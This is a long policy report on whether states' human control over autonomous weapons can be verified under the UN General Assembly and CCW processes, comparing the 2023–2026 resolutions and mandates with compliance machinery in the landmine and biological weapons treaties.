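# Verifying human control of autonomous weapons: what the UN process can and cannot check

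## Autonomous weapons, the UN bodies and the meaning of verification

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human action once a person has switched it on. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such guns have mostly fired at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians, and that machine learning and better sensors are now widening the range of both targets and places. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Governments have argued about them at the United Nations since 2013, chiefly over what role people must keep in their use. The current Geneva text calls this role "human judgement and control". A state can easily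 promise to keep it, but it is much less clear whether anyone outside that state could tell if it does.

### What the weapon does and what the person does

Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on two or three verbs. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, both define them as weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention. The UN text of September 2026 adds "identify".

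The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, shows what "select" and "engage" mean in practice. It is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and destroys itself in hitting it. It targets air-defence radars. Before launch, the crew loads the signal characteristics of the radars they want destroyed and sets the area to search. In flight, the seeker compares the radio emissions it picks up with those characteristics to identify radars of the wanted types. If several are transmitting, the onboard software chooses one, which is selection. The munition then dives and its warhead explodes, which is engagement. At launch, nobody knows which radar it will strike, when it will strike, or whether it will strike one at all. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026)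 makes this ignorance central to its case for new rules, arguing that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what will be hit, or when and where.

The crew did choose a category of target, though, and the machine found a member of it. Sari finds no authoritative answer to whether "selecting a target" covers both steps or only the second. If it covers both, people and machine share the work of selection; if it covers only the second, selection is fully automatic, but only because the definition leaves out the human part. Sari prefers the wider reading because NATO doctrine treats targeting as a long process of narrowing down candidates, in which a weapon of this kind does only the last part, and concludes that the focus should be on how the operator and system divide the work. This is also more practical for anyone trying to check human control, because they can list the steps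 and ask who or what did each one, and when, instead of arguing about a word.

The person's role in an attack would change with the Harpy's equipment. With a camera and a radio link added, an operator could watch the video, choose a vehicle and steer the munition into it. This is remote control, because a person identifies and selects the target and gives the order. If the software instead finds and chooses the vehicle while the operator watches and can call off the dive, the system is under human supervision. The operator's ability to veto the attack depends on the radio link and the number of seconds available. Without that veto, the engagement is autonomous, as with the Harpy described above.

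Some weapons fall between these categories. The US directive on autonomy has a class of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The chair of the UN expert group drew a similar line on the last day of drafting, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. When planners have picked out a particular enemy formation, people have determined the group, but the weapon counts as autonomous if planners have named only a class of objects and the system works out which ones to attack. The chair also recorded that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

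Decision-support software in a headquarters might sift drone video and intercepted signals and recommend a building as a target. An officer then approves the strike, and the military carries it out with an ordinary aircraft and bomb. Because the software informs a decision to use force but applies none itself, Sari distinguishes it from autonomous weapons, which are legally weapons and subject to the rules on weapons. This distinction may not hold in a network. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes one node capturing the data, a second validating the target and a third firing, with the roles changing as circumstances do. Read literally, the September wording could cover sensors and software that only feed data to the weapon, and it may not be possible to fix in advance which combination makes up "the system". An inspector would therefore have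 to establish what belongs to the system before examining it.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a civil-society bulletin on the talks, records that the chair asked delegations during the drafting whether a person must be in charge at the moment the weapon selects and engages a target, or can exercise control earlier by limiting the area, the time and the target type. Turkey replied, on the record in September 2026, that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of use. The timing of control affects what a state has to show. A state that exercises control in advance has to show its settings and its reasons for them, while a state that relies on a supervisor has to show what the supervisor saw and had time to do.

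### The law the weapon has to fit

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, and three of its principles recur throughout the debate. Distinction means an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is military and to minimize civilian harm.

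The third of these raises a timing problem with a Harpy. Before launch, the crew can establish that a certain type of radar is military, but not whether the particular radar the munition finds two hours later is in a hospital car park. Sari argues that the duty to confirm the target applies to the actual object, so the crew cannot fully discharge it until the weapon has found that object. The proportionality judgement must also wait, because it presupposes a confirmed military target. According to Sari, the ICRC instead wants the operator to discharge the duty completely before activation. Sari's reading demands more of record-keeping, because somebody would need to know what the sensors registered after launch as well as have evidence about the launch decision.

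### Who does what at the UN

Two sets of meetings deal with these weapons, one in New York and one in Geneva, and they have different powers.

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly in New York. The Assembly passes resolutions by majority, so no single government can block one, but its resolutions on weapons are only recommendations. The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, cannot vote or adopt resolutions, but reports to the Assembly at its request and can appeal to governments in public. In 2024 the Secretary-General did both, calling for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but that year is ending without one.

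The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty, is based in Geneva. The convention itself is general. Separate protocols ban or limit particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one determined objector can block a decision or bargain down a text, and both have happened. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that in 2021 the delegations could not agree even on how to reflect their own deliberations. They did agree in September 2026, but Austria complained afterwards of deleted paragraphs and late changes from "a few delegations", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

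The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the drafting. Despite its name, it is a meeting of government delegations. It is open to every CCW party, and other states, the ICRC and campaign groups also attend. It met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026. It also works by consensus and can only make recommendations, and the parties to the convention decide what to do with its text.

In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) drew on confidential interviews with diplomats from every UN regional group. They found that the New York meetings have covered matters left out of the CCW talks in Geneva, such as human rights law, the spread of the weapons and the risk of unintended escalation. States that want a treaty have deliberately kept the New York meetings modest to avoid losing a small group of mostly Western governments that regard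 the CCW as the only proper forum. Russia also calls discussion outside the CCW counterproductive.

In 2013 the CCW parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which ran from 2014 to 2016. They then created the GGE, which first met in November 2017 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. Late in 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate elements of a possible instrument, and in December the General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject. The Secretary-General's report came out in 2024, and informal consultations took place in New York in May 2025. The GGE adopted its set of elements on 4 September 2026. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference agreed on 21 November to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument, after some countries objected to the word "negotiate".

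### Consultation, monitoring, verification, enforcement

People often use these four words as if there were no clear lines between them. This confuses debates about oversight, because a state can accept one and refuse the next.

Consultation is talk between governments, in which one asks questions and the other answers without having to provide proof. Monitoring is gathering information about what a state does, with or without its help, through satellites, sensors, observers or published records. Verification is comparing that information with the state's obligations and judging whether it has complied. For outside oversight, someone other than that state must make the comparison, with agreed access to the evidence. Enforcement is what other states or courts do about a breach, such as imposing sanctions, prosecuting, suspending benefits or leaving the treaty.

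The INF Treaty of 1987, by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of nuclear missiles, shows that monitoring can continue after inspection ends. The treaty let each side inspect the other's sites. *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015) notes that the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, but satellites went on collecting data. Relying on monitoring alone for years was tolerable for missiles, since a launcher is a large object that a satellite can photograph in the open. Human control over a weapon leaves much less to photograph, because a munition that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may be the same aircraft with different software.

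States that accept verification do so as much from self-interest as from principle. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a 2003 handbook from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the London organisation VERTIC, argues that good verification arrangements make a government more confident that giving up a weapon will improve its security. The same reasoning applies to limits on autonomy, because a state that keeps an operator in the loop accepts slower attacks and will want some assurance that its rivals have accepted them too.

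The word "verification" has three meanings in discussions of autonomous weapons. To engineers, it means testing whether a system meets its specification. A seeker passes if it matches radar signals as its design document requires, even if the document allows it to search over a city and no foreign government has seen the test results. Military lawyers use "target verification" for the attacker's duty to confirm that a target is military. From here on, "verification" without a qualifier means checking whether a state has kept its treaty commitments.

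### Five questions for any oversight arrangement

Proposals for overseeing these weapons have many names, including confidence-building, transparency and accountability, but it is hard to tell from the name what a proposal would achieve. Five questions help distinguish the proposals.

1. Who must disclose what?
2. To whom?
3. By when?
4. Who may check it?
5. What follows if it is false?

Suppose a state declares that its loitering munitions never attack without an operator's approval. If it discloses nothing else, outsiders have nothing to check the declaration against. If it must also disclose which software version its units fly and log every approval, a false declaration can leave evidence. It also matters who receives the disclosures, because a government will tell a confidential technical body things it would never publish. Timing matters too, because an annual report does little for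 an investigator who needs data from a recent strike before it is overwritten. States usually resist most over who may open the log. If only the state's own officers may do so, outsiders learn what those officers concluded but cannot test it. And if a false declaration has no consequence, a government that expects exposure may still decide to lie.

When Turkey accepted the September text, it asked for the United Nations record to show its understanding that nothing in the text requires a state to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. That narrows the possible answers to the first question, though it leaves room for other evidence, such as operating records or supervised trials. Russia's position is harder to work around. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the other parties the following week that human control is an important part of complying with IHL,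 but that each state should decide the specific forms and methods of that control. An inspector could then have complete access to the weapon, the log and the operator, and still have no common standard for assessing them.

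## What the UN resolutions and mandates require of states

The General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 do not require states to disclose anything about their weapons, even if they voted for every resolution and attended every meeting. Each state can decide whether to declare the weapons it holds, keep records of its attacks, or let outsiders see the weapons or the records. The firmest instructions in the resolutions are addressed to UN staff.

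### Four texts in the General Assembly

A resolution opens with a preamble, in which the Assembly recalls earlier texts and states its concerns. Numbered operative paragraphs follow, and the opening verb of each shows how much the Assembly is asking, and of whom. The Assembly "decides" matters within its own power, such as its agenda, and "requests" work from the Secretary-General. When it addresses governments about their weapons, it only "encourages", "invites" or "calls upon" them.

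The first resolution, 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), has four operative paragraphs. In them, the UN General Assembly stressed that the problem was urgent, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report, asked for the views of outside organisations, and put the subject on the following year's agenda. States did not have to submit their views. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

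Resolution 79/62, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), is three times as long, but most of the extra paragraphs concern meetings. The Assembly decided to hold two days of informal consultations in New York. It called on the GGE in Geneva to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025", and on the CCW parties to "spare no effort". It also encouraged every UN member to take part in the GGE and to consider joining the convention. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution contains no mandate to negotiate a treaty, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) attributes to vigorous opposition from a few states, above all the United States.

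The operative paragraphs first mentioned negotiations a year later. Resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), calls upon the CCW parties to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". It also encourages states to hold "further exchanges" on the full range of concerns, but sets no date, format or subject for them. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

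The 2026 draft, L.37, goes further by calling for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament before the Assembly's plenary votes, approved the draft by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it.

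That is a committee vote, and the draft becomes a resolution only when the plenary adopts it. The plenary had begun on the committee's drafts by early December. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes its adoption of a Chinese text on peaceful uses of technology on 4 December, Beijing time. The plenary can move through such drafts quickly. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* covers a single morning's meeting in 2025. Adoption of the autonomous weapons text is therefore very likely, but 163 should not be treated as the plenary result, because the two votes can differ a good deal. *UN to Address Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Klare, 2023) reports that the committee approved its 2023 draft by 164 votes to 5. The plenary then gave it only 152 votes, and the UN General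 Assembly roll call for that December session lists 26 members as not voting. In 2025, Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the committee vote as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the plenary total was eight higher.

Committee votes are the fair comparison, and they show that support has hardly changed, with 164 states in favour in 2023, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. Over that period, the resolutions went from calling for views to be collected to calling for negotiations to start. Keeping the majority while asking for more is a real achievement for the states that drafted the texts. The votes are weaker evidence of what those governments would accept in a treaty, because voting yes does not commit a government to inspections, record-keeping or changes to its weapons. Some of the 163 might reconsider if it did.

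The resolutions come closest to a rule of conduct in their preambles. In 2024 and 2025 the Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that they cannot use in compliance with IHL. It also stressed the importance of the human role in the use of force for responsibility and accountability. The first statement repeats existing law and the second sets no test, so neither gives an investigator a new standard for assessing a state's conduct. The 2024 preamble also affirmed that international criminal law applies to autonomous weapons, but the 2025 preamble left this out, so the Assembly had named that branch of law only once. A commander who commits a war crime with such a weapon is still just as liable, but the omission bears on enforcement because criminal law is the part of international law under which a court could try that commander. None of the three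 adopted resolutions contains the word "verification".

### The Secretary-General's report and the 2026 deadline

In resolution 78/241, adopted in 2023, the General Assembly requested a report from the Secretary-General and asked him to seek the views of member and observer states on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems that autonomous weapons raise, and on the role of humans in the use of force. The report, published in 2024 as A/79/88, had to reflect "the full range of views received" and reproduce them in an annex. International organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies could also contribute, and the annex was to include their submissions in their original language.

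Suppose a government told the Secretary-General that an operator approves every strike by its loitering munitions. The Secretary-General's staff had authority to summarize and print the claim, but not to ask which munitions the government meant, request the approval log, or compare the claim with evidence from other sources. Because the Assembly gave nobody the job of making findings about particular states, anything in such a report about compliance or verification is an opinion or a proposal, whether it comes from a government, a campaign group or the Secretary-General.

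The annex may still be useful to an investigator, who could compare a government's later conduct with its own dated account of the part it thinks people should play in an attack. If the two conflicted, the government could reply that it had described its general policy and never promised that every unit followed it. That reply would be harder to make if the Assembly had asked for a declaration, a formal statement of what the state holds or does.

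In 2024 the Assembly welcomed the high number of submissions and drew from them one "broadly shared view", that the international community needed to act with the "utmost urgency", in particular through the GGE. The Assembly decided to discuss the report at the New York consultations and invited the CCW parties to take it into account in the GGE.

The 2024 report also included the Secretary-General's own deadline. According to *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, by the British campaign group Article 36, the report was clear that states needed to conclude new international law by 2026 and that the lack of progress in the CCW was a cause for concern. Secretary-General António Guterres had earlier issued a joint appeal for new rules with the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, which SGI's *Adoption of UN resolution marks a historic milestone toward new international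 law* dates to 5 October 2023.

The Assembly never adopted the date as its own in its resolutions, and their preambles became less ambitious. In 2024 the Assembly noted Guterres's repeated calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a binding instrument. In 2025 it noted calls to "commence" them, and Guterres's remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction". By then the GGE's chair had told governments that agreeing a binding instrument went beyond the group's mandate.

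In November 2026, six weeks before the end of the year, Guterres appealed again to states in a video message to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he urged delegates to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

### Two days in New York

The informal consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025 at UN headquarters. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 96 states there, about half the UN's membership. Resolution 79/62 also opened the consultations to observer states, international organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry.

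The programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, began with video messages from Guterres and Spoljaric and a statement by Sierra Leone's foreign minister. A UNODA official then presented the Secretary-General's report. Sessions followed on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical considerations, and on regional conferences. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute opened the legal session with a briefing, and Brady Mabe of the ICRC opened the humanitarian one. No session was devoted to compliance or verification, although a delegation could have raised either in the legal or technological session.

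Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the GGE, used the opening to explain the Geneva talks to governments that had not followed them (in den Bosch, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). He acknowledged that the experts had not settled whether people must control the weapon directly at all times or whether indirect control can be enough. He thought that an operator taking the device out of its box before use would "probably not" count as human intervention, but the group had yet to decide where the line fell or how to describe it. An inspector would need to know where that line is before using evidence about an operator to judge a state.

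The meeting produced no agreed conclusions, and the Assembly had not asked for any. Resolution 79/62 called for the discussion and for help in convening it, but not for a summary, a report or a list of commitments. The remaining record is a collection of speeches. UNODA's page has its director's closing remarks and statements from seven governments: Australia (for a group of states), Austria, Costa Rica, Germany, Iran, Kiribati and Sierra Leone. Under security considerations it lists Austria, Costa Rica, Kiribati and a university institute. The page has nothing from the United States, Russia or China. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) is a separate archive, sorted by topic and speaker, and is the better place to look for what a particular delegation said. Readers cannot tell from either collection whether a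 government answered another's question, because the format required no answers.

### The mandate agreed in November 2026

Decisions in the CCW matter more for oversight than General Assembly votes, because CCW parties can write a protocol that binds the states accepting it. Since 2023 the GGE had worked under a mandate to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate added "without prejudging its nature", which let governments that wanted a treaty draft the same paragraphs as those that wanted voluntary guidelines. This mandate, the group's first to run for three years, expired with the Review Conference in November 2026. The parties then had to decide whether to negotiate, on what, and for how long.

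Support for negotiating a treaty had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. By 4 September 2026 more than 70 states held that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a group that tracks governments' positions.

Two proposals then set out plans for a negotiation. In October 2026 a group of seven countries from several regions suggested twenty-five days of talks in 2027, ending that year with a draft protocol. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, proposed a slower schedule, with fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. Schialer was due to chair the conference committee handling the question, so his proposal was an attempt at a deal and may not reflect Peru's own preference. Both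 proposals called for a protocol, so adopting either would have settled that the talks were meant to produce a treaty.

Other governments pressed for specific terms. Løvold reports that Norway asked for a strong mandate covering prohibitions and regulations, Egypt wanted a fixed end date, and Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with current threats. Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year limit and said in advance that states should reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol or left the outcome unspecified.

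The United States and Russia wanted neither a treaty nor a commitment to negotiate one. Both had made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions leading at most to voluntary guidelines. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), from The Science Diplomat, reports that the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Asked about Schialer's text beforehand, the State Department declined to comment on ongoing negotiations, and Russia's mission in Geneva did not reply. Russia had also long objected to the New York process. When the First Committee took up the first resolution in 2023, the Russian delegate argued that it undermined the CCW's expert group, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. Russia's position would keep the subject in the one forum where its agreement is necessary and make any outcome there voluntary.

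On 21 November, the conference decided that the parties would elaborate an instrument by consensus, and left its legal nature open. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives 2028 as the target and says that Russian opposition weakened the agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attribute the weakening to big arms producers, including Russia and the United States.

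The 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while the next mandate covers the instrument itself. Both contain substantially the same clause leaving the instrument's nature open, so it could still be a treaty or a set of guidelines that no state has to follow. This is a practical obstacle to designing a system of checks, because a state has little reason to admit inspectors under a document that does not bind it.

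Delegates also have little time, with only ten working days of sessions in 2027, from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Schialer had proposed fifteen days, and the group of seven had proposed twenty-five. If 2028 adds another ten, delegates will have twenty days to write the whole instrument, whereas the GGE had thirty to write the elements. Definitions and prohibitions will probably take most of that time, because governments have argued about them for a decade, but procedures for checking compliance also need detailed drafting.

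In den Bosch told the New York meeting that all the major military powers belong to the CCW, and that an agreement reached by consensus is worth the extra time. On this view, a quick fix would have little support among states with significant armed forces. If the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out of a treaty limiting autonomy, inspectors could not check many of the most capable systems. But Løvold points out that the CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003. Four of the five governments that opposed the October resolution, all but North Korea, are parties to the convention, and under the consensus rule any one of them could hold up the instrument alone. A government could also join a consensus on general principles and withhold its agreement only from the paragraph that would allow verification.

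### What each document asks of a state

The table applies the five questions for any oversight arrangement to each document. "Open" means the parties could still write an answer into the instrument.

| Document | Who must disclose what? | To whom? | By when? | Who may check it? | What follows if it is false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241 (2023) | No duty; states may send in views | The Secretary-General, for publication | In time for the 2024–25 session | Nobody | Nothing |
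| CCW mandate of 2023 | No duty; delegations draft elements | The Review Conference receives the group's report | End of 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |
| Resolution 79/62 (2024) | No duty; states may speak at consultations | Those attending | During 2025 | Nobody | Nothing |
| Resolution 80/57 (2025) | No duty; "further exchanges" encouraged | Other states | No date | Nobody | Nothing |
| First Committee draft L.37 (2026) | No duty in its call to negotiate | No recipient in that call | No date in that call | No checker in that call | No consequence in that call |
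| CCW mandate of November 2026 | Open | Open | Open; instrument due by 2028 | Open | Open |

Only the item in the last row of the table could change what a state owes. Further General Assembly resolutions, even with stronger wording and larger majorities, will leave "nobody" in the fifth column until governments agree to have their compliance checked. The delegates who could change that entry will start from the set of elements that the GGE agreed in September, and they will need the consent of governments that have resisted binding rules of any kind.

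Consultation has nevertheless produced a text on human judgement and control that governments with opposed interests accepted, and it has made governments' positions public. A future checker would rely on both. Before the votes, a state could support "responsible" use of autonomy in general terms without making clear where it stood on a treaty. The October roll call shows which five governments opposed moving to negotiations, and the next one will show whether any of them has changed its position.

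The General Assembly process also brings in more states. More than sixty UN members have never joined the CCW, and each has a full vote in New York. According to Klare, Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who has promoted the Assembly process, valued it for its majority voting and wider discussion. Iran, which is outside the convention, spoke at the May 2025 consultations. Egypt, which signed the convention but never ratified it, pressed in the First Committee for a deadline on the Geneva negotiations. The wider New York agenda also suits states that will never build such systems but may have them used on their territory.

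In Geneva these governments can attend only as observers. Observers, including states, the ICRC and campaign groups, played a crucial role in the drafting, according to In den Bosch, who invited more of them to come. Delegations have since disputed observers' right to speak, and even if that right were secure, observers could not join or block a consensus. In New York, a country where someone else's autonomous weapons are in use could call for inspections after an attack, but it would have no part in deciding whether the instrument provides for them unless it first joined the convention.

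## What consultation can settle and what inspectors add

The delegates who have to write an instrument by 2028 could copy the compliance chapter in older CCW texts, which would be the easy course for a body that works by consensus. That chapter provides only for consultation. The treaties on landmines, biological weapons and chemical weapons handle compliance in other ways, and governments have made enough accusations under them to show how much a state can learn by asking and when it has to send inspectors.

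### What a new protocol would inherit

The nearest model is the United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, which restricts landmines and booby-traps. Article 14 requires each party to prevent and suppress violations by its own people, punish those who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol, and train its forces to comply. On each other's conduct, the parties "undertake to consult each other and to cooperate with each other bilaterally", or through the Secretary-General or other appropriate international procedures, to resolve problems of interpretation and application. Article 13 provides for an annual conference and annual reports.

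If one party suspects another of laying mines that metal detectors cannot find, which the protocol forbids, it can ask for consultations, and the other party has to take part. But the protocol sets no deadline for a reply, does not require evidence, and appoints nobody to judge the reply. The accuser can raise the matter at the annual conference, but the conference has no stated power to send anyone to the minefield. The annual reports may not help either, because a party can report on "any of" six subjects, including how it has informed its soldiers and civilians about the protocol.

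CCW drafters have copied this arrangement before. Article 11 of Protocol V, the 2003 agreement on unexploded munitions left after wars, repeats the duty to consult almost word for word.

A more useful precedent is Article 9 of Amended Protocol II, which requires parties to record where they lay mines, with the type, number, fuse, date and time. Once active hostilities end, they must give the other side and the Secretary-General the records for areas they no longer control, although they may withhold some for security reasons while either side's troops remain on the other's territory. So CCW parties that accepted this protocol have already agreed to record details of weapon use in wartime and show them to an enemy afterwards. They agreed to this so that deminers could work safely, and the protocol doesn't assign anyone to judge from the records whether the mines were lawful.

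Governments have tried several times to add stronger compliance measures to the convention as a whole. UNODA's *CCW Compliance Mechanism* traces the first proposals for a monitoring or compliance body to the original negotiations of 1978–1980, with further attempts in 1995–1996 and 2001. The parties established a mechanism for the convention and all its protocols at their Third Review Conference, according to UN Geneva's *CCW Third Review Conference Adopts Final Declaration* (2006). A chairperson's proposal in the United Nations records had cited an opinion of the UN's Legal Counsel that amending the treaty seemed the most appropriate way to do this. The parties instead used a conference decision, which did not require ratification.

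The mechanism has its own duty to consult, a reporting scheme and a pool of experts. Under the United Nations' *Draft Decision on Compliance* (2006), the version that went to the conference, each party could nominate one expert for each protocol's field. A party could then ask for help with concerns about "its own legal obligations", but could not send the experts to inspect another country's weapons. The Secretary-General would choose the experts in consultation with the party that asked, which would pay for them unless donors did. The experts would report to that party and the Secretary-General, and other parties could have a copy on request. UNODA's summary of the adopted decision also describes the pool as assistance on request, but refers to consultation through "voluntary" international procedures where the draft had "appropriate" ones.

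States use the reporting scheme, but not much. In its *Compliance Annual Reports Analysis* (2024), the CCW Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat, counted 833 reports since January 2007. On average, 38 per cent of the parties reported each year. The most reports came in 2022, when 60 of the 125 parties sent one. Forty states had never reported, and only three had reported every year. The reports contain little new information. Of the 55 states that reported in 2024, 49 had no change to report in how they spread knowledge of the convention, and 44 had none in their legislation. Autonomous weapons appeared under "other relevant matters", where some states mentioned their contributions to the GGE.

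The experts, by contrast, have apparently never had a case. The unit's analysis includes no request for their help and no instance of one party questioning another through the mechanism, and none is publicly known. This is not proof, because a state could have privately taken advice about its own conduct. But no known use in eighteen years is a poor result if the mechanism was meant to resolve doubts about compliance. The parties have also given the subject little time recently. Compliance was item 14 on the agenda for their 2025 annual meeting (United Nations, 2025). They cut that meeting from three days to one and focused on administrative and procedural decisions, according to *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025).

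### A majority vote on landmines

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, exists because states that wanted to abolish anti-personnel mines could not get CCW consensus for it. The lawyer Natalie Nunn recounts this history in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), and concludes that waiting for consensus can mean accepting the least ambitious outcome that the most reluctant states will tolerate. The new treaty's Article 8 also opens with a duty to consult, but then continues for another nineteen paragraphs, which set out what happens if consultation fails:

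1. A party sends a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other party has 28 days to answer.
2. If the answer does not come or does not satisfy, the accuser can take the matter to the next meeting of the parties. It can also propose a special meeting, which takes place if a third of the parties agree.
3. The meeting can authorize a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts. If consensus fails, a majority of those present and voting is enough.
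4. The mission gives at least 72 hours' notice and can stay for up to 14 days, with no more than seven at any one site. The host must let it into places where it could expect to find relevant facts, although the host may take steps to protect sensitive equipment and information.
5. The parties consider the mission's report and can ask the accused state to put matters right within a set time.

The CCW has no equivalent of the vote in the third step. With that vote, a state under suspicion can argue against a mission but cannot veto it. The state could still refuse the experts entry, and the convention has no force to compel it, but it would then be openly breaking its duty to admit them.

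For most of the convention's life, governments preferred to handle suspicions quietly, partly through a Committee on Cooperative Compliance. The Maputo Review Conference's *Proposed Decision Related the Implementation Machinery* made clear that such committees cannot take decisions. Such consultation can be enough. In 2013 Yemen acknowledged that mines had been laid near Sana'a two years earlier, in breach of the convention. But the government that acknowledged this had come to power after the mines were laid, so it had less reason to deny the breach.

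Thailand and Cambodia have given the procedure a harder test. On 24 July 2025, Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sent the Secretary-General a letter accusing Cambodia of breaking the ban and requesting clarification under Article 8. The Nation's *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable over newly planted landmines* reports Cambodia's position that the devices were old and that nobody had laid new ones. Thai officials replied that Cambodia had not addressed the specific incidents. At the December meeting of the convention's parties, Thai officials showed what they described as video of Cambodian personnel training to plant PMN-2 mines, according to The Nation's *Thailand tells Ottawa Convention meeting that Cambodia violated landmine ban*. Thailand's foreign minister asked the Secretary-General to help set up an independent fact-finding mission. The minister also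 asked what would happen after the next casualty if a state could plant mines "and simply deny it without consequence".

By then more than four months had passed since the letter. Whoever is right, this is about as easy a case as consultation will get. Mines stay in the ground, and experts can dig them up and examine their wear, their markings and the soil around them. Even so, the two governments could not settle by correspondence whether the mines were new. An attack by a loitering munition leaves fragments and a crater, which do not show whether an operator approved the strike.

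### Biological weapons: three accusations without an inspector

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention make a good comparison because each bans an entire class of weapon, most of the world's states belong to both, and the forbidden materials are similar to ones that hospitals and factories use. The biological convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. Its parties promise in Article V to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

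The United States raised the first serious case in 1980, when it asked Moscow to explain an anthrax outbreak that had killed at least 66 people in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Nobody outside the Soviet Union had a right to visit the facility. Moscow kept to its explanation until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. It also emerged that the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, had run the largest biological weapons programme in history after joining it.

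Review conferences in 1986 and 1991 tried to make Article V more useful by allowing any party to call a formal meeting of all the others. Cuba was the first to do so. It alleged that on 21 October 1996 a US State Department crop-sprayer had released a substance while crossing the island. The crew of a Cuban airliner had seen a mist coming from the aircraft. In December, farm workers in Matanzas province found their potatoes infested with *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect that Cuba said had never been present there before. When Cuba asked for an explanation, the United States said that the aircraft had been flying to Colombia for anti-drug work, with permission to cross Cuba, and that the pilot had released smoke to make sure the airliner saw the plane.

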